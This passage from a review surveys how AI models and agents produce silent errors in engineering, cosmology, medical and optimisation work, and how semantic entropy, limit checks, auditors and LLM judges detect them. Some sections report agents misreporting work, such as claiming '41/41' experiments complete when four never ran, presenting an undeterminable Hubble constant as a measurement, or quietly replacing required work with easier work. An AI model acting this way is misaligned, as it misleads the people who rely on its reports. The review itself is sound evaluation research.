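2. Some cities have an odd number of connections in this network. Joining them in pairs costs at most half as much as the best route.
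3. Together, these connections form a round trip that may pass through some cities more than once. Skipping the repeat visits doesn't raise the cost.

The third part holds only if travelling directly between two cities never costs more than going through a third. Air fares often break that rule, so a proof that relies on it without checking would fail for such fares.

Yang and colleagues gave the 34 tasks to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5. Without further help, the best of them, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 26% of the tasks. The researchers also tried supplying lemmas (smaller results that the proof can use), the correct final ratio, or both. These are the error counts for all four models together, without a template to guide the reasoning:

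| Extra information | Skipped computations | Missing edge cases | All logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 24 | 272 |
| Lemmas | 25 | 19 | 230 |
| Correct ratio | 43 | 32 | 285 |
| Both | 28 | 29 | 222 |

The lemmas reduced logical errors overall but barely affected skipped computations. The models skipped more computations when they had only the correct ratio, which would fit the habit of working backwards from a known answer. The evidence is weak, though, because the increase disappeared when the models also had the reasoning template (32 skipped computations without the ratio and 31 with it).

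When the models were given no extra information, skipped computations and missing edge cases each made up less than a tenth of the logical errors. Those labels don't cover every omission, because the models also often used a lemma without checking its conditions, which is the same omission as using Euler's formula without checking the slenderness. Yang and colleagues count these cases as unsupported inferences or overgeneralisations, and unsupported inference was by far the most common error, with 160 instances. In another 106 errors, the models left out or contradicted a constraint stated in the problem, but Yang and colleagues give no separate figure for the constraints left out.

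GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, was also the judge that produced the counts, although human reviewers checked its work. The tested models are no longer the newest, and current ones would probably have higher success rates.

*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a missing sub-analysis. A model receives a partial solution to an equation in whole numbers that ends with the product of two factors equal to zero. The next step should be to take each factor in turn and list the whole-number solutions that meet the problem's constraints. Several models went straight to a final answer instead. Others multiplied the factors out again, undoing the previous step, or tried unrelated algebra.

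Suppose a model is asked to solve (x − 2)(y − 3) = 0 and x + y = 7. If it sets only the first factor to zero, it finds x = 2 and y = 5. That solution is correct, but the model has missed x = 4 and y = 3, which comes from setting the second factor to zero.

Kuang and colleagues attribute the skipped steps to a "shortcut bias" in models trained to get final answers right. As evidence, they compare scores on ordinary mathematics tests with scores for choosing the next step of a partial solution. GPT-5.2 scored 99.0% on a 2025 competition for strong high-school students, but only 41.0 out of 100 on choosing the next step.

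That comparison has limits. Llama 4 Maverick scored 15.9% on the competition and 46.1 on planning the next step, so the planning score doesn't measure only mathematical skill. It measures similarity to one reference step, and a model that combined two steps or took a different valid route could lose points. Kuang and colleagues also limited the length of the answers. When models had to plan a whole solution in 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), a large Qwen3 model that reasons at length scored 7.2, against 40.2 for a much smaller one, but the large model may have run out of tokens. The individual cases are therefore better evidence of skipped steps than the averages are.

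### What a missing step does to later ones

An early omission could in principle make every later step wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this in *Fragile Thoughts* by giving 13 models partly worked solutions to school word problems. In one problem, a bench supports 1,000 pounds, and John wants to stay 20% below that limit. He weighs 250 pounds, so he can lift 1,000 − 200 − 250 = 550 pounds. The researchers gave the models a solution that calculated the 200 pounds but left out both subtractions, then asked for the answer.

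On 100 problems of this kind, average accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 93.0%, and nine of the 13 models showed no drop. The largest drops were in two small models, Ministral 3B (from 78% to 63%) and Ministral 8B (from 96% to 86%). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps before answering, while Ministral 3B guessed.

False steps reduced accuracy much more than missing steps did. When Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the result of one calculation instead of removing steps, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on average. GPT-4o mini lost 25 points from false results and none from missing steps. A model can redo a missing subtraction using the numbers in the question, but when a false result is already written down, the model may use it in later steps, as weaker models often did.

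Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment shows that capable models can repair a visible gap, but it didn't test whether they notice a gap in work that looks finished, so it doesn't establish that omissions are mostly harmless. In the school problems, the solution stopped before reaching an answer, so a model had to fill the gap to finish. The column calculation reaches an answer without the slenderness check, and none of its later steps uses the result of that check. A program can also solve the shortened tritium equation without any sign of a problem.

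### Steps that experts skip too

Experts also leave out steps, and their work would be unreadable if they wrote down every one. A senior engineer may see at a glance that a column is slender enough for Euler's formula and not write the check down. A model may also have made a check in its reasoning and left it out of the answer. Counting every unwritten step as an error would mark a lot of good work as wrong.

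The rubric that He and colleagues use to review mathematical papers deducts nothing for a trivial skip, such as a routine piece of algebra, and 5 to 10 points for a suspicious one, where the missing part might hide a real difficulty. Explicit errors are a separate category. The agent that checks proofs inside their system is much stricter and rejects any proof with an unjustified step. The two standards suit different purposes. Readers benefit from a short proof, but inside the system another agent can easily write out every step, and one missing inequality can invalidate a whole paper.

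Other graders of mathematical proofs make a similar distinction. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) counts a gap as a critical error only if the proof depends on the doubtful step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) lets a model skip short computations but not long stretches of algebra. It also tells the model beforehand not to call steps trivial. If the model does so anyway, the grader assumes that the model cannot derive them.

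That assumption is sensible for a model, though it would be rude to a human expert. An expert who skips a step can usually supply it on request, and their years of other work give readers some reason to believe they can. A model's fluent answer is much weaker evidence that the model could supply a missing step.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses a checker that tries to expand each step of a proof into a more detailed derivation with the same conclusion. If the checker finds no valid expansion, it flags a possible gap.

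An answer that says only "by Euler's formula" skips the step of checking that the column's slenderness is above the limit. The 2.0 m column meets this condition, so the omission is harmless. The 1.0 m column does not, so Euler's formula doesn't apply to it. A grader can't tell which omission is serious by reading the two answers, and has to fill in the missing step by calculating the slenderness.

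## What tools and multi-step work add

When an agent's code crashes, the agent gets an error message and can fix the code, but a wrong equation produces no error message. If an agent wrote a program that applied Euler's formula to the 1.0 m column, the program would run the first time and save 606 kN to a file, and the next step would use that number as an input. Researchers call this a silent failure, meaning a wrong result with no error message, warning or expressed doubt.

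### Errors that survive execution

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) looked for such failures in CMBAgent, an open-source system of agents for cosmology research. They gave it 14 computations and four research tasks. The computations use CAMB, a standard program that predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. CAMB's main output is a curve of the pattern's strength at each angular scale, which is labeled by a whole number ℓ. Larger values of ℓ mean finer detail.

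In the tenth computation, most runs went wrong like this:

1. The agent left out an option called raw_cl. Without it, CAMB multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, a convention that makes the curves easier to plot. The task needed the values without that factor.
2. The code ran without an error, because both versions of the curve are legitimate outputs.
3. The output file had the right columns and covered the right range, but the values were too high by a factor of around 100,000. At ℓ = 1,000, for example, the factor is about 159,000.
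4. Any later step that read the file would find a smooth curve in the expected format and have no reason to reject it.

In every run of this computation, the agent also omitted the term for gravitational waves' contribution to one part of the signal. That omission caused no error message either.

### Scoring the computations

Three systems each attempted every computation ten times, for a total of 420 trials. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The first was the bare model, which answered once with no tools. The second was CMBAgent, which could work for up to 50 rounds. The third was CMBAgent with access to CAMB's documentation.

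The execution score is 1 if the output file has at least two columns of numbers, covers at least 95% of the reference range and has at least 95% as many points as the reference. Otherwise it is 0. The values themselves don't affect the score.

The parameter score comes from reading the agent's code without running it. For each physical setting in the reference solution, Rawat and Flek compare the agent's value θ with the reference value θ*:

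ε = min(|θ − θ*| / |θ*|, 1)

parameter score = 1 − Σ w·ε / Σ w

If the agent omits a setting, ε is 1. The weight w is 2 for the five settings that change the whole curve, such as the Hubble constant, and 1 or 1.5 for the others.

The numerical score compares the agent's curve y with the reference curve y*:

numerical score = 0.2·S₁ + 0.3·S₂ + 0.5·S₃

S₁ = 1 − (root-mean-square error) / (range of y*)

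S₂ = 1 − average of |y − y*| / ((|y| + |y*|)/2)

S₃ = 2·Cov(y, y*) / (Var(y) + Var(y*) + (mean of y − mean of y*)²)

S₁ measures the typical error in height, and S₂ measures the percentage error. S₃, the concordance correlation coefficient, is high only if the two curves agree in shape, scale and level. Negative values count as 0. The final score is the parameter score times the numerical score, or 0 if the execution score is 0. In the tenth computation, an agent could get every physical setting right and still score almost 0, because a curve 100,000 times too high brings all three parts of the numerical score to about 0.

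Rawat and Flek then sort every trial into one of four classes:

| Class | Execution | Parameter score | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Code failure | 0 | Any | Any |
| B. Wrong parameters | 1 | Below 0.5 | Any |
| C. Wrong computation | 1 | At least 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| D. Correct | 1 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 |

The bar for "correct" is low, since a trial with 0.5 on both scores would pass with a final score of 0.25. Rawat and Flek also flag a class C trial as a probable unit error if S₃ is above 0.8 and S₁ is below 0.7, but this rule would miss the error in the tenth computation. If a curve is wrong by a constant factor k, S₃ can be at most 2k/(k² + 1), which exceeds 0.8 only when k is between 0.5 and 2.

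The bare model scored about 0 overall, and about 91% of its trials were code failures. CMBAgent without documentation averaged 0.62 for execution, 0.54 for parameters and 0.18 for numerical agreement, with a final score of 0.15. With documentation, it averaged 0.96 for execution and 0.95 for parameters, and its final score was 0.85. The paper's abstract compares 0.85 with about 0, which is the bare model's score, but documentation alone raised CMBAgent's score from 0.15.

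The middle system's code ran much more often than the bare model's, but about 47% of its trials were wrong computations, or roughly three-quarters of the trials that produced valid output. Being able to run code and retry removed many of the crashes but left wrong curves in their place. A user would have noticed the bare model's failures at once, because there was usually no usable file.

Documentation helped only with what it covered. Even with it, CMBAgent scored 0.09 on the tenth computation and 0.02 on the fourteenth. In the fourteenth, it correctly computed how well a correction worked at each angular scale, but then averaged the results into a single number, although the task required the whole curve. According to Rawat and Flek, the documentation doesn't prescribe the units or the final processing for these two tasks.

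GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a current agent would make such mistakes.

### A number the data cannot supply

The first research task shows a different problem, in which the agent can do every computation correctly and still report a measurement that the data don't support. Rawat and Flek gave CMBAgent a file of data on Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all have nearly the same true brightness. They asked it to fit the Hubble constant H₀, which is the universe's current expansion rate, and Ω_Λ, the share of the universe's energy that is dark energy.

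The apparent brightness m of a supernova depends on its true brightness M and its distance d in megaparsecs:

m = M + 5 log₁₀ d + 25

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a larger number means a fainter object. In the standard cosmological model, the distance is c/H₀, where c is the speed of light, times a function D of the supernova's redshift z and Ω_Λ. Substituting this gives:

m = (M − 5 log₁₀ H₀) + 5 log₁₀(c·D(z, Ω_Λ)) + 25

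H₀ and M appear only inside the first bracket, which has the same value for every supernova. The data can therefore determine the value of the bracket but not H₀ on its own. If H₀ were 10% higher, every supernova would be closer and look 0.21 magnitudes brighter, but making the true brightness 0.21 magnitudes fainter would cancel this exactly. The data can measure Ω_Λ because it changes how brightness varies with redshift.

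To measure H₀, an astronomer needs a distance anchor, such as a nearby galaxy that has had a supernova and whose distance is known by another method. The anchor fixes M, and H₀ then follows from the bracket. The file contained no anchor. A careful analyst would report Ω_Λ and say that these data cannot determine H₀.

Four of CMBAgent's five runs finished, with an average Ω_Λ of 0.722, close to the published 0.720 ± 0.020. All four also reported a value of H₀ as a real measurement, with no warning.

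Rawat and Flek say that the reported H₀ simply reflects the range the agent allowed, from 50 to 90. Fitting the file's distance moduli directly would also give a meaningless value. These moduli are differences m − M, so whoever made the file had already assumed a value for M, and that assumption would determine the fitted H₀. The result would be sharply defined, which would make it even easier to mistake for a measurement.

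Part of their criticism of the agent is unfair. They say it added H₀ as a free parameter without authorisation, but the prompt printed in the paper specifies exactly two free parameters, H₀ and Ω_Λ. The agent's fault was leaving out the warning, which it could have included when it was asked to comment on the results.

For the research tasks, Rawat and Flek score each quantity by its distance from the published value, in units of the published uncertainty σ*:

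recovery score = max(0, 1 − |θ − θ*| / 3σ*)

The supernova task scored 0.97, because the score covers only Ω_Λ and leaves out the quantity that the data could not determine. These are the results for all four tasks:

| Task | Runs finished | Recovery score | What the agent did not flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernovae | 4 of 5 | 0.97 | A Hubble constant the data cannot determine |
| Rotation of a galaxy | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | Implausible estimates of its dark matter |
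| Masses and radii of planets | 5 of 5 | 0.73 | Different models and results between runs |
| Gravitational lenses | 1 of 5 | 0.00 | A consistent offset from observed values |

The galaxy task has a similar problem. A galaxy's rotation speed at different distances from its centre depends on both the mass of its dark matter and how concentrated that mass is, and many combinations of the two fit the data about equally well. The five mass estimates varied by a factor of about 800. One run's output included a note about the elongated shape of the fit, a sign of this problem, but none of the runs produced a caveat about the estimates.

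A low recovery score can also come from a small error. In the lensing task, the only run that finished gave a ratio of about 1.05, compared with a published 1.019 ± 0.008. That is only 3% too high, but it scores zero because the published uncertainty is small. Rawat and Flek don't name the models used in the four research tasks, and five runs per task are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### A missing input

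The supernova file didn't contain the information needed to find H₀. Agents can also fail when a missing input is easy to recover. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered tasks from two existing tests of agents, one input at a time, by removing information, adding irrelevant material or introducing an error. They kept only altered tasks that an agent could still solve.

One task asks how much value a company adds by buying another. The formula is:

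value added = (X − Y) × Z

Z is the target's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, here $466 million. The buyer pays Y = 4.5 times those earnings. The market values the buyer at X = 17.1 times its own earnings. The formula assumes the market will value the target's earnings at the same multiple after the purchase. The answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million.

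Xu and colleagues deleted the figure 17.1 from the agent's notes on an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in the slide deck the agent had been given. The agent searched the deck only for the target's earnings, because its notes mentioned only those. It then calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported $2,097.0 million.

That figure is the purchase price. The agent used a real formula and multiplied correctly, but because it lacked an input, it applied the formula to the wrong question. The user's instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant was a clue, but the agent dismissed it as irrelevant. The agent could also have asked the user for the missing number, and the graders would have accepted that.

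To see how common this behaviour was, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. The agent did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that someone had altered the input.

By design, these 30 runs exclude every case in which the agent detected the problem and recovered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also the most fragile of ten models on the professional tasks, where the alterations cut its score by 46.6%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2.5% for Kimi-K3. A strong model can therefore often handle a missing or misleading input, though Kimi-K3 lost 28.1% on the other test.

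Changes that caused no error message seem to have done the most harm. For Hunyuan-3-High, a model from Tencent, giving a tool a false description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. The tool with the false description still worked, so the agent got no sign that it had misunderstood the tool. But each group had only about 20 tasks, so these drops are net losses of four tasks and one task.

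### Results that later steps reuse

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, traced errors from the code to the written conclusions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduce a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease. The original analysis estimated how quickly patients gained or lost good vision, using a Cox model, which measures how much a factor raises or lowers the rate of an event.

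In one run, the agent had a detailed plan that called for splitting each patient's follow-up into intervals. It wrote the analysis in Python but split the data too finely, producing 83,088 rows instead of the 35,949 in the reference analysis. The code still ran, and a standard measure of how well the statistical model ranks patients came out at 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the reference, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one.

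In the same run, one effect came out in the wrong direction. The agent's summary reported as a finding that patients who started with better vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent evidently recognized that the result was odd, but it explained the result instead of going back to check the code.

The same wrong formula can also give a good number in one run and a bad one in another. The plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model and explained why. All eight runs that completed the planned analysis put it in anyway. In four of them, the estimated effect of initial vision was between 1.22 and 1.26, well below the reference value of 1.434. In the other four, it was about 1.43. A grader who compared only this number with the reference would have passed half of the runs. (The paper isn't entirely consistent about this error. A note to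 its results describes the injection count as a required variable that the agent handled incorrectly.)

Errors don't always grow as work passes from one step to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models in turn revise answers to questions from ten fields. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each model could correct or remove doubtful claims because it rewrote the whole answer, whereas a step that reads a number from a file usually can't. The study covers only factual claims, which a model may be able to judge from the text alone.

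### Longer projects

In professional work, the agent often has to find out which conditions apply. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, gives agents 85 engineering jobs, such as sizing cables or designing a roof deck. The jobs come with an average of 61 project files each, including outdated versions and irrelevant sheets. The best combination of model and software, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, scored 50.6%.

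For about half of the jobs, each part of the design gets a score:

s = 0.4p + 0.6·G·O

Here p is the share of all constraints that the design meets, and O measures how good the design is, for example by its cost. G is 1 if the design meets every "hard" constraint (those on safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. On these jobs, the best system's designs met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the parts met every hard constraint.

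These two figures are compatible because a single failure sets G to 0. If a part had ten hard constraints and the agent had an independent 91% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 39% of the time. Engineering safety works the same way, since a column that fails only the buckling check can still buckle.

Han and colleagues don't count wrong equations, so some of the failures may have come from misread files or poor layouts. They also had an agent attempt each of these jobs in advance and redesigned the ones it did well on, which partly explains the low scores.

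Agents can leave out even more work in research projects. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research projects, most proposed by scientists from US national laboratories as follow-ups to their own papers. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions. An LLM judge found that 120 fell short of the required method or protocol and that 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation.

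The study's best-known figure, 114 of 135, counts papers that failed an integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its code or its numbers contradicted the records. A paper could fail the check even if every equation was suitable.

An agent's own checks can fail to catch a missing analysis, as happened in one example from Claude Fable 5. The agent planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but that program took its list of experiments from the first. It reported "41/41" experiments complete, although four planned ones had never started. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the omission.

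Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent checked its own work too leniently in 58. In 21, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement and then reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. This last behaviour leaves the job unfinished, but a reader of the paper would at least know about the problem.

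In later steps, an agent can also use a number from the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appears 24 times in the agent's files but never for that result. This is similar to misapplying an equation, since the number is real but used in the wrong place.

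The figure of 114 also depends on which model does the grading. GPT-6 Astra graded all of the papers, including the ones it wrote, which had the best integrity results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many on integrity as GPT-6 Astra had.

### Well-posed problems

These results contrast with the best scores on physics exams. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, Huang (2026) built an agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and ran it five times on the theory papers of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. It got full marks every time. Huang acknowledges that the model may have seen the problems in training, because the exam was public before the model's release.

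The most obvious difference is that an olympiad problem supplies the data, has a definite answer, and leads the student through the derivation in a series of smaller questions. The student rarely has to decide which analysis to do. Huang also converted the text of the papers by hand, cropped the figures, and corrected a figure that contradicted another. An engineer with 61 project files has to do that kind of work before starting on the physics.

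Even so, stating the requirements clearly is not enough. Lee and colleagues told their agents every condition the papers had to meet, and the plan from Wu and colleagues explicitly excluded the variable that the agent then included.

Outside feedback is a less likely explanation for the perfect scores. The olympiad agent could run code to take measurements from figures, but it got no feedback on whether its physics was right. CMBAgent got plenty of feedback from running code but still produced many wrong curves. More time doesn't seem to help much either. Lee and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long a given agent worked on a paper and how many of the conditions it met.

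Checking may explain more of the score. For each question, Huang's agent wrote four separate solutions and then combined them, which gave it a chance to notice disagreements. This matters when questions are linked, because an early mistake can mislead the model in all the later ones. But Huang didn't test the agent without this step, so its effect on the score is unknown.

Huang also asked the same model to look for errors in the exam and its official solutions. It found three, which Huang confirmed. One was in a graph of the speed v at which objects orbit a spherical galaxy at a distance r from its centre. The mass inside the orbit is v²r/G, where G is the gravitational constant. This mass can't decrease as the orbit gets larger, but the printed graph implied that it did. Many of the failed analyses lacked this kind of physical check. In the column calculation, for example, nobody compared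 the stress with the yield stress.

Wu and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of the problem statement and checking, because they varied both on the same data. When the agent received only the study's goals, seven of nine runs mistakenly excluded 184 eyes, apparently because the code used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". With a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right patients, but all eight included the forbidden variable.

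Checking made a larger difference. A Cox model assumes that the effect of each factor stays constant over time. The agent did not test this assumption in any of the original runs and mentioned it in only one. When Wu and colleagues later asked explicitly for such diagnostic tests, the agent performed them in 17 of 18 runs, so it had been able to do the step but had left it out because nobody asked. Several of the main variables in the published reference analysis violated the same assumption, so comparing the agent's numbers with that analysis would not have revealed the missing test.

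## Finding the errors without a reference answer

An engineer usually asks a model for a column's failure load because nobody has worked it out yet. Without a reference calculation, the engineer can ask the model again, test the answer against physical limits, compare the calculation with the problem statement, or have another model or a person check the work.

### Agreement between repeated answers

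A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test for errors. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
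3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ p·ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. H is zero when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers spread across different groups.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including one of mathematical word problems. They measured how well entropy identified wrong answers by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on the exact wording.

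Suppose we ask a model ten times for the failure load of the 1.0 m column. These are some possible results:

| Answers of 391 kN (right) | Answers of 606 kN (wrong) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

The entropy is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. A model that always uses Euler's formula without checking the slenderness looks as certain as one that always checks it.

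Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model learned from faulty data, and write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) recorded cases where a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. They asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 multiple-choice questions on basic mechanics 100 times. It chose the right option every time on 11 questions and the same wrong option every time on two. Semantic entropy would be zero for all 13, although the answers to two of them (15%) were wrong. On one of 26 questions about electricity and magnetism, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option in 87 trials and never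 chose the right one.

GPT-5.1 got 76% of the mechanics trials and 57% of the electricity and magnetism trials right overall. Deutsch and Oca supplied the questions as screenshots and accepted only a letter as the answer, so the model might have done better if it had received the questions as text and been able to write out its working.

Disagreement between runs is still worth looking for. In the eye-disease study by Wu and colleagues, all eight runs with a detailed plan included a variable that the plan ruled out, but their estimates fell into two groups of four. Anyone comparing the runs would have had a reason to look at the code. If all eight estimates had matched, the mistake would have been much harder to notice.

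### Units, limits and physical bounds

Another option is to test whether the answer is physically possible. The simplest such test is a units check, which requires only the formula and the units of its inputs. If the column calculation had used the length instead of its square, the result would have been in N·mm, not N, and the check would have revealed the error.

The 606 kN answer passes because its error lies in a factor that has no units. Let x again be the square of the column's slenderness divided by the square of the limiting slenderness. Both formulas then give the load as the area times the yield stress times a pure number:

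Euler: P = A·σY·1/(2x)

Johnson: P = A·σY·(1 − x/2)

The units are the same in both, so a units check can't tell which formula applies.

A limit check tests a formula at an extreme value where the right result is obvious. As the column's length shrinks to zero, so does x. Johnson's formula then gives A·σY, or 491 kN, the load at which the whole cross-section yields. Euler's formula gives an infinite load, so it must fail for short columns. This check doesn't show whether a 1.0 m column is short enough for Euler's formula to fail.

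Comparing the answer with the yield load catches the error at 1.0 m, but only because 1/(2x) is greater than 1 there. For this bar, that holds at lengths below about 1.11 m, while Euler's formula is outside its valid range up to about 1.57 m. Just above 1.11 m, it overstates the strength by a third and still gives a load below the yield load. The following table compares the checks at two lengths:

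| Check | 1.0 m column (55% too high) | 1.2 m column (21% too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Passes | Passes |
| Load below the yield load | Fails | Passes |
| Slenderness above the limit | Fails | Fails |

Only the slenderness check catches both errors. That check is the applicability condition the model left out, so only someone who already knows the condition would think to run it.

Limit checks can also catch part of an error. In the blood-sodium case from Wang and colleagues, the model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 instead of 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100). Its answer of 135.4 is a plausible sodium level. But the correction should be zero when the patient's glucose is 100, and the model's formula would still add 1.6. This check exposes the missing subtraction but not the wrong coefficient, because any coefficient multiplied by (100 − 100) gives zero.

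### Comparing the problem, the model and the code

In some fields, a checker can compare the calculation with the problem piece by piece. One such field is optimisation modelling, where a company describes a decision in words and a language model turns it into a mathematical model and then into code for a solver. The mathematical model has variables (the quantities to decide), constraints (the rules) and an objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise, such as total cost).

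Researchers usually grade this work by comparing the final objective value with a reference. Li, Guo and colleagues argue in *OptArgus* (2026) that the values can match even when the agent has changed the problem.

Suppose a company needs to transport 100 people in minibuses that hold 20 and cost $300 each. The number of minibuses has to be a whole number, but the code allows fractions. The solver still returns the correct answer of five minibuses and $1,500. If the company reuses the code for 110 people, the solver will return 5.5 minibuses and $1,650, when the correct answer is six minibuses and $1,800.

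To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues had 13 models attempt 484 problems, and specialists reviewed all 6,292 outputs. The objective value matched the reference in 4,788 outputs, but the specialists found structural errors in 580 of those, about 12%. The share varied by model, from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained specially for this kind of work.

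Counting these hidden errors also changes which model looks best. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, another specialised model, had the highest rate of matching values (90.3%), but only 71.9% of its outputs were fully correct. Kimi-K2.5 had a slightly lower match rate (88.6%), but 85.1% of its outputs were fully correct.

OptArgus is a system of agents that looks for such errors without using the objective value. It checks whether the mathematical model expresses the problem text and whether the code implements the mathematical model. An output is sound only if both are true. The system works as follows:

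1. A coordinating agent reads all three parts and chooses which specialist agents to call. The four specialists cover the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code.
2. Each specialist lists suspected errors, with evidence and a label from a catalogue of 83 error types.
3. The system removes duplicates and warnings that are only side effects of another error.
4. Fixed rules rank the remaining errors. If none remain, the system reports nothing.

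Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single prompt that used the same catalogue and the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Test | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs with no false alarm (484 cases) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors with the exact type listed first (1,266 cases) | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 on the outputs of the 13 models (6,292 cases) | 0.521 | 0.617 |

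F1 combines precision, the share of flagged outputs that are really wrong, with recall, the share of wrong outputs that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because about a third of the 6,292 outputs were wrong and a detector that flagged every output would score 0.498. The single prompt barely beats that score, and OptArgus beats it by a moderate margin. The clearest gain is in false alarms, which fell from about half of the correct outputs to 15%.

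The outputs also came from models well below the current best. Li and colleagues left out stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, because those models made too few errors on the problems.

This kind of audit works best when the problem text contains the rule that the model broke. The column problem gave a yield stress that the answer never used, so an auditor comparing the two could ask why. Comparing the text, the equation and the code can't reveal an omission that all three share. The workflow from Jeon and colleagues would be harder to fault this way because the code did what the user asked. The tritium code likewise matched the publication it came from.

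### Trained detectors and LLM judges

Instead of writing rules for each field, researchers can train a model on examples of faulty work, or ask a general-purpose model to act as the judge. Badave and colleagues tried both on their industrial trajectories. They trained three detectors:

| What the detector reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.613 |
| Each step, compared with the steps before it | 0.689 |
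| The whole trajectory at once | 0.599 |

The best of these detectors would rank a faulty case above a sound one only about 69% of the time. The dataset has 225 trajectories, so the detectors had little training data.

The LLM judge did better, with an F1 of 0.855. However, humans found hallucinations in 68% of the trajectories, so flagging everything would score 0.812. A more informative measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

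κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge and the human reviewers agreed on 176 of 224 trajectories, or 78.57%. But the judge flagged 177 trajectories and the humans flagged 153, and two reviewers flagging at random at those rates would agree 60.62% of the time. Kappa, the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieved, is therefore (0.7857 − 0.6062) / (1 − 0.6062), or 0.456.

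The judge's agreement with human labels varied by type of error. Kappa was 0.613 for procedural hallucinations, the type that covers most omitted steps, and the judge found 78 of the 95 that humans had labelled. For conclusions that don't follow from their premises, kappa was only 0.211, and the judge found 4 of 21. This suggests that a judge is better at noticing a skipped tool call than a faulty argument.

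These figures probably overstate how well the judge would do in real work, because its prompt included the expected answer. The judge that Zheng and colleagues calibrated on heat-shield problems also had a reference solution.

A similar problem affects the best-known result from this study. Badave and colleagues drew their tasks from *AssetOpsBench* (2025), an industrial test that assigns several yes-or-no flags to each trajectory. One flag, "clarity and justification", predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.908. Hallucinations appeared in 94.3% of trajectories without the flag and 9.1% of those with it.

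The AUC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of the share of faulty trajectories flagged and the share of sound ones left unflagged. The published rates correspond to 149 of 154 faulty trajectories flagged and 50 of 59 sound ones left unflagged, which gives the reported AUC to within rounding.

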